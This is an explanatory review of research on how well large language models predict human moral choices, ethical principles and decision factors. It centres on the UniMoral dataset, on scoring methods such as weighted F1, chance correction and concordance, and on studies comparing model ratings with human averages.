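# How well large language models predict human moral choices, principles and decision factors

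## What it means to predict a moral choice, and how predictions are scored

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue text that a user gives it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Psychologists and computer scientists have started to test how well the models predict what people think and do about moral problems. Researchers usually give the same dilemma to a group of people and to a model, then compare the answers. The meaning of the result depends on exactly what the model had to predict and how the researchers scored it.

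*Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (Kumar and Jurgens, 2025) presents UniMoral, a dataset of dilemmas in six languages. In one dilemma, a teacher finds that a student has plagiarised a large part of a thesis. The student is the only carer for a disabled relative and is counting on the degree to get a better job. The teacher can report the plagiarism or let it pass. A model has four things to predict about this case. The action choice is which of the offered actions a person says they would take. The ethical principle is the kind of moral reason that the choice expresses, such as following rules. A decision factor is an influence on the choice, which here might be the teacher's professional responsibilities or sympathy for the student. The consequence is what would follow from the action. When asked about reporting the student, one participant wrote only that "there would be potential harm to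 the student".

A model can be right about a person's choice, principle or decision factor and wrong about the other two. Two teachers may report the student, one because the rules require it and the other out of concern for classmates who did their own work. When Kumar and Jurgens test the principle or the factor, they therefore tell the model which action the person chose and ask it to infer the reason.

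Much of the demand for such predictions comes from social scientists who want simulated survey participants. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) lists lower costs and access to hard-to-recruit groups among the hoped-for benefits. Another use is moral advice. *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models* (Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues, 2026) cites experimental evidence that a model's advice can influence what its users decide, so it matters whether the model can predict how other people would react to an action it recommends. Software agents that act for someone, for instance by answering their mail or spending their money, would need to predict what that particular person would choose, which is much harder than predicting what most people would choose.

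### What is right, what people do, and what the model would do

A moral verdict is a judgment that an act is right, wrong, permitted or blameworthy. It differs from an action choice, and both differ from a forecast of how people behave. Studies of language models often conflate the three.

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) gave models scenarios in which someone witnesses a crime, varying how serious the crime was and how close the witness was to the culprit, from stranger to family member. Each model was then asked one of three questions: "Is it right to report it in that situation?", "Do people report it in that situation?" or "Do you report it in that situation?" The six models, all from 2024 or 2025, included Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mini. On average, they answered yes more than nine times in ten when asked what is right or what they would do themselves, but only about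 half the time when asked what people do. When the burglar was the witness's best friend, for example, OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting him is right but that people do not do it, out of loyalty.

The same model gives quite different answers to "Do you report?" and to a question about what people would do, so anyone who reads the first answer as a forecast of human behaviour will mistakenly conclude that the model knows little about people. The experiment has a similar weakness, because the researchers checked the models' forecasts of behaviour against moral judgments. Four annotators went through 80 of the cases and decided whether each crime *should* be reported. The researchers concede that they cannot tell how well the forecasts match what people really do.

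People's answers also depend on the question. In *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, 240 participants answered either "Is it acceptable to…" or "Would you do…" for 24 dilemmas. How close the participant was to the potential victim influenced answers to "Would you do…" more than answers to "Is it acceptable to…". Small changes in wording matter even within one type of question. *Moral judgment reloaded* describes an earlier finding that people judge a transgression more severely when the question contains "wrong" or "inappropriate" than when it contains "forbidden" or "blameworthy". *Virtual Morality* starts from the many cases in which people act differently from how they say they will, but most datasets of moral dilemmas record only what people say.

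Predicting people's moral choices doesn't settle which choices are right. Philosophers call the study of what makes acts right normative ethics, and the study of how people judge them descriptive ethics. Clausen and colleagues surveyed 45 datasets for testing the moral judgments of language models and found that many treat ordinary people's answers as the moral truth, for example by reporting a model's "accuracy". They prefer the word "agreement", and I think they are right, because even a perfectly representative sample would only establish what a population believes.

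### Principles, factors and foundations

Kumar and Jurgens illustrate the ethical principles with the example of a found wallet. Deontology judges an act by whether it follows moral rules or duties, so the finder hands the wallet to the police. Utilitarianism judges an act by how much well-being results from it, so the finder might give the money to charity. Rights-based ethics requires respecting what other people are entitled to, which means returning the wallet to its owner. Virtue ethics is concerned with the character of the person acting, so a conscientious finder returns the wallet and also checks whether anything else is missing.

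Real choices rarely fit only one principle. Returning a wallet can follow a rule, respect a right and show good character. Participants in UniMoral therefore rated how well each principle fitted their choice, from 1 to 5, and the highest rating became the label. UniMoral also described the principles to them more loosely than philosophers do. It described utilitarianism as doing good for the majority, but a utilitarian could decide that a grave loss to a few people outweighs a small gain to many. The label records how a participant understood their own choice, and a philosopher might classify the same action differently.

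Decision factors are a broader category, and UniMoral lists eight: emotions, morality, culture, responsibilities, relationships, law, politeness and sacred values. Participants can say which factors influenced them, as they did in UniMoral, or researchers can infer them from an experiment. For example, if people would report a stranger for burglary but not a brother, the relationship influenced their choice, whatever reasons they give.

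According to moral foundations theory in psychology, all humans share a few innate types of moral concern, called foundations, which each culture develops in its own way. Care is concern for kindness and preventing harm. Fairness is concern for just treatment and opposition to cheating. Loyalty is allegiance to one's group, and authority is respect for legitimate leadership and social order. Purity, which some researchers call sanctity, is concern for cleanliness and self-discipline. A newer questionnaire splits fairness into equality, the same treatment for everyone, and proportionality, reward or punishment in line with what a person did. The theory is the most common psychological framework in the datasets that Clausen and colleagues surveyed, though they note that critics find the choice of foundations arbitrary and the theory too centred on Europe and the United States.

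### The average, the spread and the individual

Suppose people rate the teacher's decision to report on a scale from −4 (very wrong) to 4 (very right). The average is 0 if half of them answer −4 and half answer 4, but also if everyone answers 0. A model that predicts 0 gets the average right in both cases, but its prediction doesn't show that people in the first case disagree sharply.

Ahn and colleagues name the levels of success. A model has item-mean fidelity if its average prediction for each question matches the human average. It has distributional fidelity if its predictions also vary as much as human answers do. It has individual fidelity if each prediction matches the particular person it is about. Shuffling a model's predictions among the participants leaves the average and spread unchanged but pairs each prediction with the wrong person, so only individual fidelity is lost.

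To predict an individual's choices, a model needs some information about that person. Researchers supply it through a persona prompt, which tells the model to answer as a person with a given description, set of values or demographic profile, or through a few-shot prompt, which includes one or more of the person's earlier answers. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model used that information well. If six of ten teachers would report the student, predicting "report" for all ten is right six times without using any information about the individual teachers. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that use simulated respondents. By their criteria, 35 tested only the average answers, 11 tested the spread of answers, and 6 compared predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions. None of those 6 checked whether the model did better than predicting the average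 for everyone.

Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, add that across these levels a model should also reproduce how people's judgments relate to each other. Psychologists often care about these relationships, for example whether people who suspect an actor of hostile motives also think worse of the actor's character. A model may match the average of each rating and still get that relationship wrong.

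### Correlation and error

For ratings, the most common score is a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, and Spearman correlation measures how well their rank orders agree. Mean absolute error is the average distance between the model's ratings and the human ones:

mean absolute error = (1/N) × Σ |model rating − human rating|

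Dropping the absolute value signs gives the signed bias, which shows whether the model rates too high or too low overall. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), a study of models that grade text, reports all of these measures together. An invented example shows why that is good practice.

| Act | Human mean | Model A | Error of A | Model B | Error of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
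| 2 | −1 | −2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Model A's ratings are always double the human ones, so the correlation is a perfect 1, but they are off by 1.5 points on average. The signed bias is 0 because the errors in the two directions cancel. Halving the ratings would make them match the human ones exactly. Model B rates everything 0 and is also off by 1.5 points on average. Its correlation is undefined because its ratings never vary, and no rescaling would improve them. Average error alone therefore doesn't distinguish a model that ranks all the cases correctly from one that doesn't rank them at all.

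High correlations can hide worse faults than exaggeration. Wu and Dreher had people and models rate the character of a physician who either kept silent about fraudulent billing or disclosed it in one of three ways. Across these four conditions, the average ratings of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, correlated with the human averages at 0.92. But the model rated the physician who stayed silent and the one who went to the press almost the same (4.09 and 4.08 on a six-point scale), so it missed a contrast central to the scenario. A high correlation across only four averages is weak evidence. The crime-reporting study had a milder mismatch between correlation and accuracy. Spearman correlations with the annotators were above 0.90, but the mean absolute error was about 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1.

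### Classification scores, chance and the human ceiling

Action choices, principles and factors are categories, so they need a different score, weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 100. For each category, F1 combines precision (the share of the model's predictions of that category that were right) with recall (the share of true cases the model found). Weighted F1 averages these scores, weighting each category by its frequency. With the ten teachers, a model that always predicts "report" has 60% precision and 100% recall for reporting, which gives an F1 of 75. Its F1 for staying silent is 0. Weighting these scores by 0.6 and 0.4 gives 45, well below the model's 60% accuracy and slightly below the roughly 50 that coin tosses would score.

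That last figure is the chance level, the score that random guessing would get. It depends on the number of options: about 50 for two actions, 25 for four principles and 12.5 for eight factors, if each option is equally common. Raw scores on these tasks are therefore not comparable. A chance-corrected score puts them on one footing by measuring how much of the distance between chance and perfection the model covers:

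chance-corrected score = (score − chance) / (100 − chance)

A score of 60 on two actions, 40 on four principles or 30 on eight factors comes to 0.2, a fifth of the way from chance to a perfect score. A negative result means the model did worse than guessing. The chance level can also depend on the marking rules. When a UniMoral participant gave several principles the same top rating, Kumar and Jurgens accepted any of them as correct, which raises the probability of guessing correctly above one in four.

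A score of 100 is often impossible because people disagree with each other and with themselves. The best score any predictor could expect, given this disagreement, is called the human ceiling. If six teachers in ten would report the student, a predictor that knows only the dilemma cannot expect to be right about more than 60% of them. Knowing the individuals would help, but people sometimes answer the same question differently at different times. Two studies of kidney allocation measured this inconsistency. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), participants decided which of two patients should get a scarce kidney, and saw some pairs again over as many as ten sessions. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) followed 1,227 people through five sessions with six repeated pairs, and found that answers were steadier for some pairs than for others. The ceiling therefore varies between dilemmas,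 and a single figure for a whole dataset is an average.

Ahn and colleagues estimated such a ceiling from a survey in which about 2,000 people answered the same questions twice, typically four weeks apart. The questions were not mainly moral ones. Of the variation in how people departed from the average answer, 61.2% was stable and the rest was noise that no predictor could match. Some researchers score predictions relative to the ceiling. Ahn and colleagues cite work by Park and colleagues, who built simulated people from two-hour interviews and reported that these reproduced participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants themselves did two weeks later. The 85% is a share of human consistency, not the share of answers that were right.

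Dividing a model's accuracy by the ceiling, the accuracy with which people reproduce their own answers, still credits the model for knowing the average answer. On that same repeated survey, a public dataset that Toubia and colleagues collected, Ahn and colleagues found that a simulation based on GPT-4.1-mini reached 89.0% of the ceiling. Predicting the average answer for everyone reached 92.6%.

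## A dataset that tests choices, principles and decision factors together

Most datasets of moral problems record one kind of answer, usually a moral verdict or an action choice. If a model predicts choices well on one dataset and reasons badly on another, the difference may come from the dilemmas or the participants, so reasons aren't necessarily harder to predict. UniMoral largely avoids this problem because many of its participants chose an action and then rated the principles behind their choice and the factors that influenced it. The Association for Computational Linguistics gave Kumar and Jurgens a Best Resource Paper award for UniMoral in July 2025.

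### Where the dilemmas come from

Kumar and Jurgens started with three tests from moral psychology. In Lawrence Kohlberg's Moral Judgment Interview, people justify their answers to hypothetical dilemmas, and the researcher grades their reasoning against six stages of moral development. In James Rest's Defining Issues Test, people rank considerations by how much they matter to the decision, and in Georg Lind's Moral Competence Test, they rate arguments on both sides. Kumar and Jurgens took 18 dilemmas from these tests and removed two repetitive ones, leaving 16. In one, Heinz considers stealing a drug he cannot afford that might save his dying wife. Another is the trolley problem, where pulling a lever diverts a trolley from five people to one. Some are less dramatic, such as a school board's choice between funding special education and funding a programme for gifted students.

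Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model from Meta, then wrote variations on these 16 seed cases. Kumar and Jurgens paired each seed with each of the nine decision factors then on their list (legality and rules were still separate), which gave 144 pairs. For each pair, the model first described the seed, including the decision maker's role and emotions. It then wrote a similar dilemma driven by the chosen factor, and finally removed the motivation, leaving only the facts and an open question. The study used two sets of 144 dilemmas, so the model presumably wrote two for each pair, although Kumar and Jurgens describe only one.

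The same model proposed the two most obvious actions in each dilemma, whether or not they were moral, and reworded them to hint at what the person would lose. In one dilemma, a police officer called Kevin has to arrest his cousin for a serious crime on circumstantial evidence. He can make the arrest, sacrificing family ties and perhaps an innocent man's freedom, or investigate further and risk letting the real culprit find more victims.

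Another 200 dilemmas came from Reddit. Kumar and Jurgens used five forums where people describe personal conflicts and ask for advice or judgment, the best known of which is r/AmItheAsshole. They excluded edited posts, posts of fewer than 50 words, and posts that mentioned Reddit or linked to other pages. They used Llama-3.3-70B to turn the rest into about 400,000 short dilemmas with two possible actions each. To get a varied selection, they sorted a random 10,000 of these into 200 clusters by topic and kept the most central dilemma from each cluster.

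All the dilemmas were originally in English. A translation model, SeamlessM4T-v2, translated them into Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Russian and Spanish, and people then checked the translations. The checkers seem to have missed an error in the example that Kumar and Jurgens print. The Chinese version of Kevin's second option includes the risks of delay but leaves out the action, which is to hold off on the arrest and investigate. If a participant who read the Chinese version and one who read the English version gave different answers, they may not have been choosing between the same two actions.

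### What the participants answered

Kumar and Jurgens recruited participants through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies, and ran a long and a short version in each language. In the long version, each person worked through seven dilemmas. For each one, they chose an action and explained the choice and its consequence. They also rated from 1 to 5 how well each of the four ethical principles fitted the choice and how much each decision factor influenced it. The list had eight factors by then, because a pilot had shown almost no difference between legality and rules. In the short version, each person only chose an action, for 30 dilemmas.

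Three people answered each dilemma. The long version had 194 dilemmas per language, which makes 582 sets of answers, and the short version had 294, which makes 882. The total over six languages is 8,784, which matches the appendix. The main text gives 5,256, probably by mistake, since that is the total if only the long version is multiplied by three (582 + 294 = 876 per language). Each person answered seven dilemmas, so the ratings of principles and factors in each language come from only about 83 people.

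At the end, participants filled in two questionnaires about their values. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2 scores each person on six moral foundations, with equality and proportionality counted separately. Geert Hofstede's Values Survey Module covers six cultural dimensions, including individualism and the acceptance of unequal power. Participants also gave demographic details and described themselves in their own words.

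Choices split almost evenly between the two options. Speakers of all six languages rated virtue highly, but Arabic and Hindi speakers also favoured respect for rights, Spanish speakers the good of the majority, and Russian speakers following rules. Morality was the most influential factor in every language. This is a problem for a prediction test because "morality" is a vague answer to what influenced a moral decision, and a model could be right fairly often by always predicting it. Kumar and Jurgens don't report how well that strategy would score.

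### How the models received the questions

Kumar and Jurgens tested three models. Phi-3.5-mini, from Microsoft, has about 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers learned in training. Llama-3.1-8B, from Meta, has 8 billion. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B is a Llama model of the same size that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to imitate the step-by-step reasoning of its much larger R1 model. All three came out between July 2024 and January 2025 and were small by the standards of the time.

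For the action choice, a model received the dilemma, the two options and some information about one participant, and had to pick the option that this person chose. For the principle and the factor, it also learned which action the person chose. (A further task, in which models wrote out the consequence of an action, had a different method of scoring.) Each prompt contained one of four cues about the participant:

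- Moral values: the six moral foundations, ranked by how highly the person scored on each.
- Cultural values: the person's results on Hofstede's dimensions.
- Self-description: the person's own introduction, used as a persona prompt.
- Earlier answers: a few-shot prompt with the person's response to another dilemma, including the principle or factor if the model had to predict one.

The ranking of moral values doesn't show how strongly a person holds each one. Someone who cares intensely about loyalty and little about anything else can have the same ranking as someone who values all six foundations almost equally. Hofstede's survey measures differences between societies, so it may reveal little about how two people from the same country differ.

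The question about principles doesn't quite match what the participants rated. They saw plain phrases such as "following rules" and "acting with good character", while the models had to choose between the terms deontological, utilitarian, rights-based and virtuous. A model could give a philosophically defensible answer, such as calling the return of a wallet rights-based, and still be marked wrong because the person rated good character highest. The question about factors was closer to what people rated, because it asked for the most important factor in the person's decision.

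Kumar and Jurgens counted a predicted principle as correct if it was among the person's top-rated ones, and they scored factors similarly. They reported weighted F1 for choices, principles and factors.

### Scores for choices, principles and factors

Three models, four cues and six languages give 72 scores for each type of prediction. The best score for choices was 66.4, from Phi-3.5-mini in English with moral values as the cue. Llama-3.1-8B had the best scores for both principles and factors. It scored 57.0 for principles in Spanish with moral values as the cue, and 38.6 for factors in Russian with earlier answers as the cue.

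These maxima overstate how well the models predict, because the highest of 72 scores is partly luck and the results vary widely. Llama scored 57.0 on the Spanish dilemmas, but Phi scored 17.1 on the same dilemmas with the same cue. When predicting factors given earlier answers, Llama scored 38.6 in Russian and 15.7 in Hindi. If the options are equally common, 8 of the 72 scores for choices, 18 of those for principles and 4 of those for factors were below chance.

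Some of the lowest scores may come from models that kept giving the same answer, which lowers weighted F1 to about 33 when two actions are equally common. A score below chance therefore does not necessarily mean that a model predicts the opposite of people's moral judgments. Seven of the eight choice scores below 50 came from the DeepSeek model, which averaged 51.0 on choices, compared with 57.3 for Phi and 59.9 for Llama. So its training in step-by-step reasoning did not help it predict what people choose, though the instruction to answer without an explanation may have put it at a disadvantage.

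### Whether information about the person helped

Averaging the scores over models and languages gives these results for the four cues:

| Cue | Choices | Principles | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral values | 57.0 | 32.7 | 26.7 |
| Cultural values | 55.2 | 30.6 | 19.9 |
| Self-description | 56.8 | 32.7 | 29.3 |
| Earlier answers | 55.3 | 35.4 | 27.3 |

Kumar and Jurgens' results don't establish their conclusion that cues such as moral values and self-descriptions "greatly enhance performance", because they report no run in which a model received the dilemma without a cue. In predicting choices, the best cue scored less than two points above the worst. The results also don't rule out that a model could do just as well by ignoring the participant and picking the more popular action. Ahn and colleagues found the same gap in most studies of simulated survey participants.

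Earlier answers may help models predict principles because the models can copy them. The example in the prompt contains the principle that the same person rated highest in another dilemma. If people tend to favour the same principle throughout, a model can get many answers right by copying that label, without working out how the person reasons. Scoring the copied label on its own would test this explanation, but Kumar and Jurgens don't report such a score.

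Cultural values had the lowest average for all three predictions, but the drop for decision factors is mostly due to one model. Llama averaged 33.6 on factors with self-descriptions but 11.3 with cultural values, below the 12.5 expected from guessing. Phi scored only about two and a half points lower with cultural values than with self-descriptions. Llama's drop may be due to the wording of the cultural values prompt, so it is weak evidence that cultural values don't help predict people's decision factors.

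Kumar and Jurgens write that even the best cue did not predict choices significantly better than chance. For principles, only earlier answers did, while predictions of factors were significantly above chance. They don't say which statistical test they used, and their statement about choices is hard to reconcile with their own scores. When Llama had the participants' self-descriptions, it scored between 61.6 and 66.2 in all six languages. These scores are modest, but guessing is an unlikely explanation for them, because someone guessing on 194 questions with two options would get more than 57% right only about one time in forty.

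### Languages and Reddit posts

The averages also vary by language. Each figure here is the mean of twelve runs, one for each combination of model and cue:

| Language | Choices | Principles | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 58.1 | 37.2 | 27.2 |
| Spanish | 59.5 | 32.8 | 26.2 |
| Russian | 57.6 | 35.8 | 29.1 |
| Chinese | 56.2 | 29.4 | 23.2 |
| Arabic | 53.0 | 31.3 | 25.2 |
| Hindi | 52.0 | 30.6 | 23.8 |

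The models do best in English, Spanish and Russian on all three predictions. On choices, they covered 19% of the distance from chance to a perfect score in Spanish and only 4% in Hindi. Kumar and Jurgens suggest that Arabic and Hindi have less high-quality training data, more complicated word forms and more variation between dialects.

Those explanations are plausible, but the study cannot separate them from several others. Every version except the English ones went through machine translation. Kumar and Jurgens also chose their prompts by testing candidates on English data and then translated the best ones, which may have favoured English further. Prompt wording matters a good deal for models of this size. *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 1,000 general instructions on three small models, with UniMoral as one of three benchmarks. For Llama-3.1-8B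 in particular, the choice of instruction strongly affected how much its accuracy varied across languages.

Differences between participants may also partly explain the gap. If the three Hindi speakers who answered a dilemma disagreed with one another more often than the three Spanish speakers did, every predictor would score lower in Hindi, regardless of how well it processed the language. The gap also varies by model. With self-descriptions, Llama scored 64.1 on Hindi choices and 66.1 on English ones, while Phi and the DeepSeek model both fell below 50 in Hindi.

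The models also did worse on the Reddit dilemmas than on those based on psychological tests, in all languages. The difference was modest for choices and larger for principles and factors. Kumar and Jurgens attribute it to the noise and ambiguity of real situations, but Llama had already rewritten the Reddit posts as short dilemmas with two options, which must have removed much of the noise. How Llama wrote the test-based dilemmas may matter more. It built each one around one factor from a list, and the models later had to choose from nearly the same list. The last rewriting step removed the motivation, but the facts that made the factor relevant probably remained. That would explain why the gap is wider for factors than for choices, though it explains the gap in principles less easily.

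### Are choices easier to predict than reasons?

The raw scores suggest that models predict choices fairly well, principles less well and decision factors badly. Kumar and Jurgens themselves write that the models did worse on factors than on the other two. But the three predictions have different chance levels. Correcting for them in the English results, which don't depend on translation, gives a fairer comparison:

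| Prediction | Options | Chance level | Mean score | Chance-corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action choice | 2 | 50 | 58.1 | 0.16 |
| Ethical principle | 4 | 25 | 37.2 | 0.16 |
| Decision factor | 8 | 12.5 | 27.2 | 0.17 |

For choices, the chance-corrected score is (58.1 − 50) / (100 − 50), or 8.1 points out of a possible 50. For factors, it is 14.7 points out of a possible 87.5. Both are about a sixth of the distance between guessing and a perfect score, so factors are no harder to predict than choices once the number of options is taken into account. Over all six languages, the chance-corrected score is slightly higher for factors (0.15) than for choices (0.12) or principles (0.10).

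This comparison makes the predictions of principles and factors look better than they are, because it ignores ties for the highest rating, which make a random guess more likely to be correct. Kumar and Jurgens mark random performance in their charts but don't explain whether it allows for ties, and they don't report how common ties were.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If people's ratings were spread evenly from 1 to 5 and were independent of one another, a random guess would match a top-rated principle 36% of the time and a top-rated factor 25% of the time. The English averages of 37.2% and 27.2% would then be barely better than guessing, and the chance-corrected scores would fall to about 0.02 and 0.03. The score for choices would stay at 0.16, because a participant can choose only one action.

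Real ratings won't follow this pattern, because people who give high marks to everything create more ties and people with a clear favourite create fewer. UniMoral is public, so anyone can count the ties and calculate the true chance level. Until someone does, the scores don't show whether these models are better at predicting what people choose or why they choose it. The claim that factor predictions were significantly above chance is also in doubt if the test behind it assumed a chance level of 12.5.

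### What a perfect score would mean

The corrected scale also has a maximum of 100, which almost certainly no predictor could reach. Kumar and Jurgens don't report a human ceiling or how often the three people who answered a dilemma agreed. Suppose all three agreed on half the dilemmas and split two to one on the rest. A predictor that always named the majority's choice would match everyone on the first half and two people in three on the second, or about 83% of answers overall. The ceiling for factors could be lower still, since three people have more ways to disagree over eight factors than over two actions, although the tie rule raises it.

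It is also unclear whether the labels for principles and factors capture the real reasons for a choice. Participants chose first and explained afterwards, and people don't always know why they judge as they do. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes material on reasoning and decision-making, describes what the psychologist Jonathan Haidt calls moral dumbfounding, where people are sure that an act is immoral but cannot give a reason. Participants in UniMoral had to rate every factor, even if they didn't know why they had made their choice. If someone protected a relative out of loyalty but gave the highest rating to "morality", a model that answers "relationships" may be right about the cause but be marked wrong.

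### Newer models

Kumar and Jurgens tested small models without fine-tuning them (training them further on examples of the task). The scores are therefore a poor guide to what a much larger model could do, or a model that had seen some of the participants' answers. Later studies have only partly filled this gap. Zhang and colleagues also used small models, and their main results combine UniMoral with benchmarks of mathematics and academic knowledge, so those results don't show how well the models predicted moral choices.

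Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, tested 13 open-weight models with up to 70 billion parameters. The current version of the study includes Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, both from 2026. They report a weighted F1 of 75 for English choices on UniMoral, with much lower scores in some other languages. The earlier average of 58.1 came from a harder task, because Kumar and Jurgens asked models to predict each participant's choice, while Farid and colleagues asked for the majority choice of the three participants. In the example above, where half the dilemmas split two to one, predicting the majority every time would score 100 on the newer task and about 83 on the older one. Farid and colleagues also let the models reason step by step before answering, so the newer models are one of several possible reasons for the higher score.

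Model size alone doesn't seem to explain much. Qwen3.5-27B had the best average across all the moral tests that Farid and colleagues ran, but Llama-3.1-8B, the small model that Kumar and Jurgens also used, beat two models with 26 and 32 billion parameters. None of the 13 models tested was among the strongest commercial systems of 2026. Farid and colleagues scored only action choices on UniMoral, so their results don't show whether newer models are better at predicting principles and decision factors.

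## Agreement with average human ratings

UniMoral has answers from only three people per dilemma, too few to show what a population thinks. Other researchers collect ratings from a large group and ask a model to predict the average. Averaging cancels out much of the disagreement between individuals, so the average is easier to predict than one person's rating. Correlations between models' ratings and human averages are often above 0.9, which led to a dispute about whether models could replace people in psychology experiments.

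Delphi was an early attempt to predict people's moral judgments. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), its developers trained it on 1.75 million moral judgments, mostly from educated crowd workers in the United States. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) note in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* that Delphi did much better than general-purpose models such as GPT-4, but also inherited biases and cultural limitations from its training data. Models without Delphi's special training can still come very close to average human ratings.

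### A correlation of 0.95

*Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, July 2023) compared GPT-3.5's moral ratings of 464 acts with average human ratings. The acts came from five published studies and ranged from shouting at a waiter to pulling a person out of the way of a car. The paper used text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI released in late 2022. The model's ratings, on a scale from −4 to 4, had a correlation of 0.95 with the human averages. It also beat Delphi on this test.

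Before the model rated the 464 acts, Dillion and colleagues showed it 16 others from one of the five studies as a sample of how people use the scale. They also checked that it had not memorised the published scenarios. Within the study that supplied the 16 examples, the correlation with human ratings stayed above 0.93 for each gender and age group. This doesn't show that the model can predict how groups differ, because one set of ratings can correlate highly with every group if the groups broadly agree.

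Dillion and colleagues suggest that moral ratings may be unusually easy to predict because they depend heavily on a few obvious features, such as whether the act was intentional, whether it caused damage and whether the victim was vulnerable. GPT-3.5 did worse when moral intuitions conflicted. It didn't condemn coaches who rooted for the opposing team, although people did, and it judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did.

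Their conclusions were more cautious than the article's title suggests. They called the 0.95 result "just one anecdote" and expected models to be most accurate about Western, English-speaking people. They also warned that a model tends to reduce many people's views to the most common one, so each model can serve as only a single participant. They thought that "human participants are safe for now", but that models could help researchers develop ideas, try out questions and check results already obtained from people.

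### What a high correlation can hide

In a 2025 *Scientific Reports* paper, Matthew Grizzard and colleagues tested text-davinci-003 again, along with GPT-4o from 2024. The models predicted how 940 people would rate 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. Their predictions correlated highly with the human averages but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) summarises the results.

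The two models also used only 9 and 16 different scores across the 60 situations, while the human averages took 57 different values. Averaging may explain part of this difference, since an average over many people can take almost any value and a single answer usually can't. Even so, the models gave the same score to situations that people rated quite differently.

A correlation can be this high even when individual predictions are off, as the human averages published by Schröder and colleagues show. They collected new ratings from people in the United States for 30 of the acts that Dillion and colleagues had used. All 30 acts are clearly good or clearly bad, with no average rating between −1.96 and 2.40. The ratings of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, correlated with these averages at 0.99, but so would ratings of 3 for every good act and −3 for every bad one.

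The correlation is much lower when calculated separately for good and bad acts. Among the 14 bad acts, GPT-4o-mini's ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.56. Among the 16 good acts, the correlation was about −0.1, so the model's ratings did not show which good acts people admired most. These figures are rough because there are few acts in each group and people rated the acts within each group similarly. The 464 acts in the original study varied more in intensity, so that study's correlation of 0.95 probably reflects more than sorting good from bad.

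The same ratings confirm that models exaggerate. GPT-4o-mini gave a more extreme rating than people did to 29 of the 30 acts, and it was off by 0.9 points on average. Penn State's *Concordance Correlation Coefficient for Measuring Agreement* describes a measure that penalises such errors:

concordance = 2 × covariance / (variance of model ratings + variance of human ratings + squared difference between the two averages)

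The invented Model A, which doubled every human rating and still had a perfect correlation, has a concordance of only 0.8. But GPT-4o-mini's concordance on the 30 acts is still 0.96, because concordance also depends mostly on the large difference between good and bad acts. To find out whether a model's ratings distinguish mild wrongs from serious ones, researchers need to test it on wrongs alone.

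The models' errors also depend on the kind of act, so researchers can't correct the ratings just by shrinking them all. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with average human ratings of violations of each moral foundation, using one of the five sets of scenarios behind the 464 acts. The models ranked the violations roughly as people did. On average, though, they rated violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. The largest gap was for loyalty, which fits GPT-3.5's failure to condemn the disloyal coaches. The human ratings date from 2015, so changes in people's attitudes may explain part of the gap between models and people.

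### Changing the meaning with a few letters

For a harder test, Schröder and colleagues wrote a second version of each of the 30 acts that changed the meaning but kept most of the words. For example, they replaced "shame" with "shave" in "Person X cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him". They randomly assigned 374 people to rate either the original or the reworded sentences. Four models rated both versions ten times after seeing some example ratings, as in the earlier study.

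These are some of the average ratings:

| Change of wording | People, before → after | GPT-4o-mini, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to "shame" → "shave" him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Setting traps to kill "stray cats" → "rats" | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Campaigning to release "wrongfully" → "rightfully" convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
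| "Took a shortcut" → "ran" on a marathon course in order to win | −2.51 → 1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |
| Closing a lift door before an elderly "neighbor" → "mosquito" could get in | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |

The human average changed from good to bad or from bad to good for eight of the 30 acts, and most of the others moved towards neutral. GPT-4o-mini's average never changed sides. The other models also reacted less than people did, whose ratings shifted by 2.20 points on average:

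| Model | Correlation with people, original wording | Correlation with people, new wording | Average shift in the model's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

Centaur is Llama-3.1-70B with further training on people's answers in psychology experiments, but that training made no clear difference here. The 2023 study used text-davinci-003, not GPT-3.5-Turbo as Schröder and colleagues say, so their test of GPT-3.5-Turbo is a close but not exact repeat.

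People's ratings of the original sentences correlated at 0.54 with other people's ratings of the new ones. Reusing the original ratings would therefore have predicted the new ones about as well as GPT-4o-mini did and slightly better than GPT-3.5-Turbo did, so a correlation of about 0.5 doesn't show that a model picked up the changes in meaning. Llama and Centaur did a little better than the reused ratings, so they picked up some of the change.

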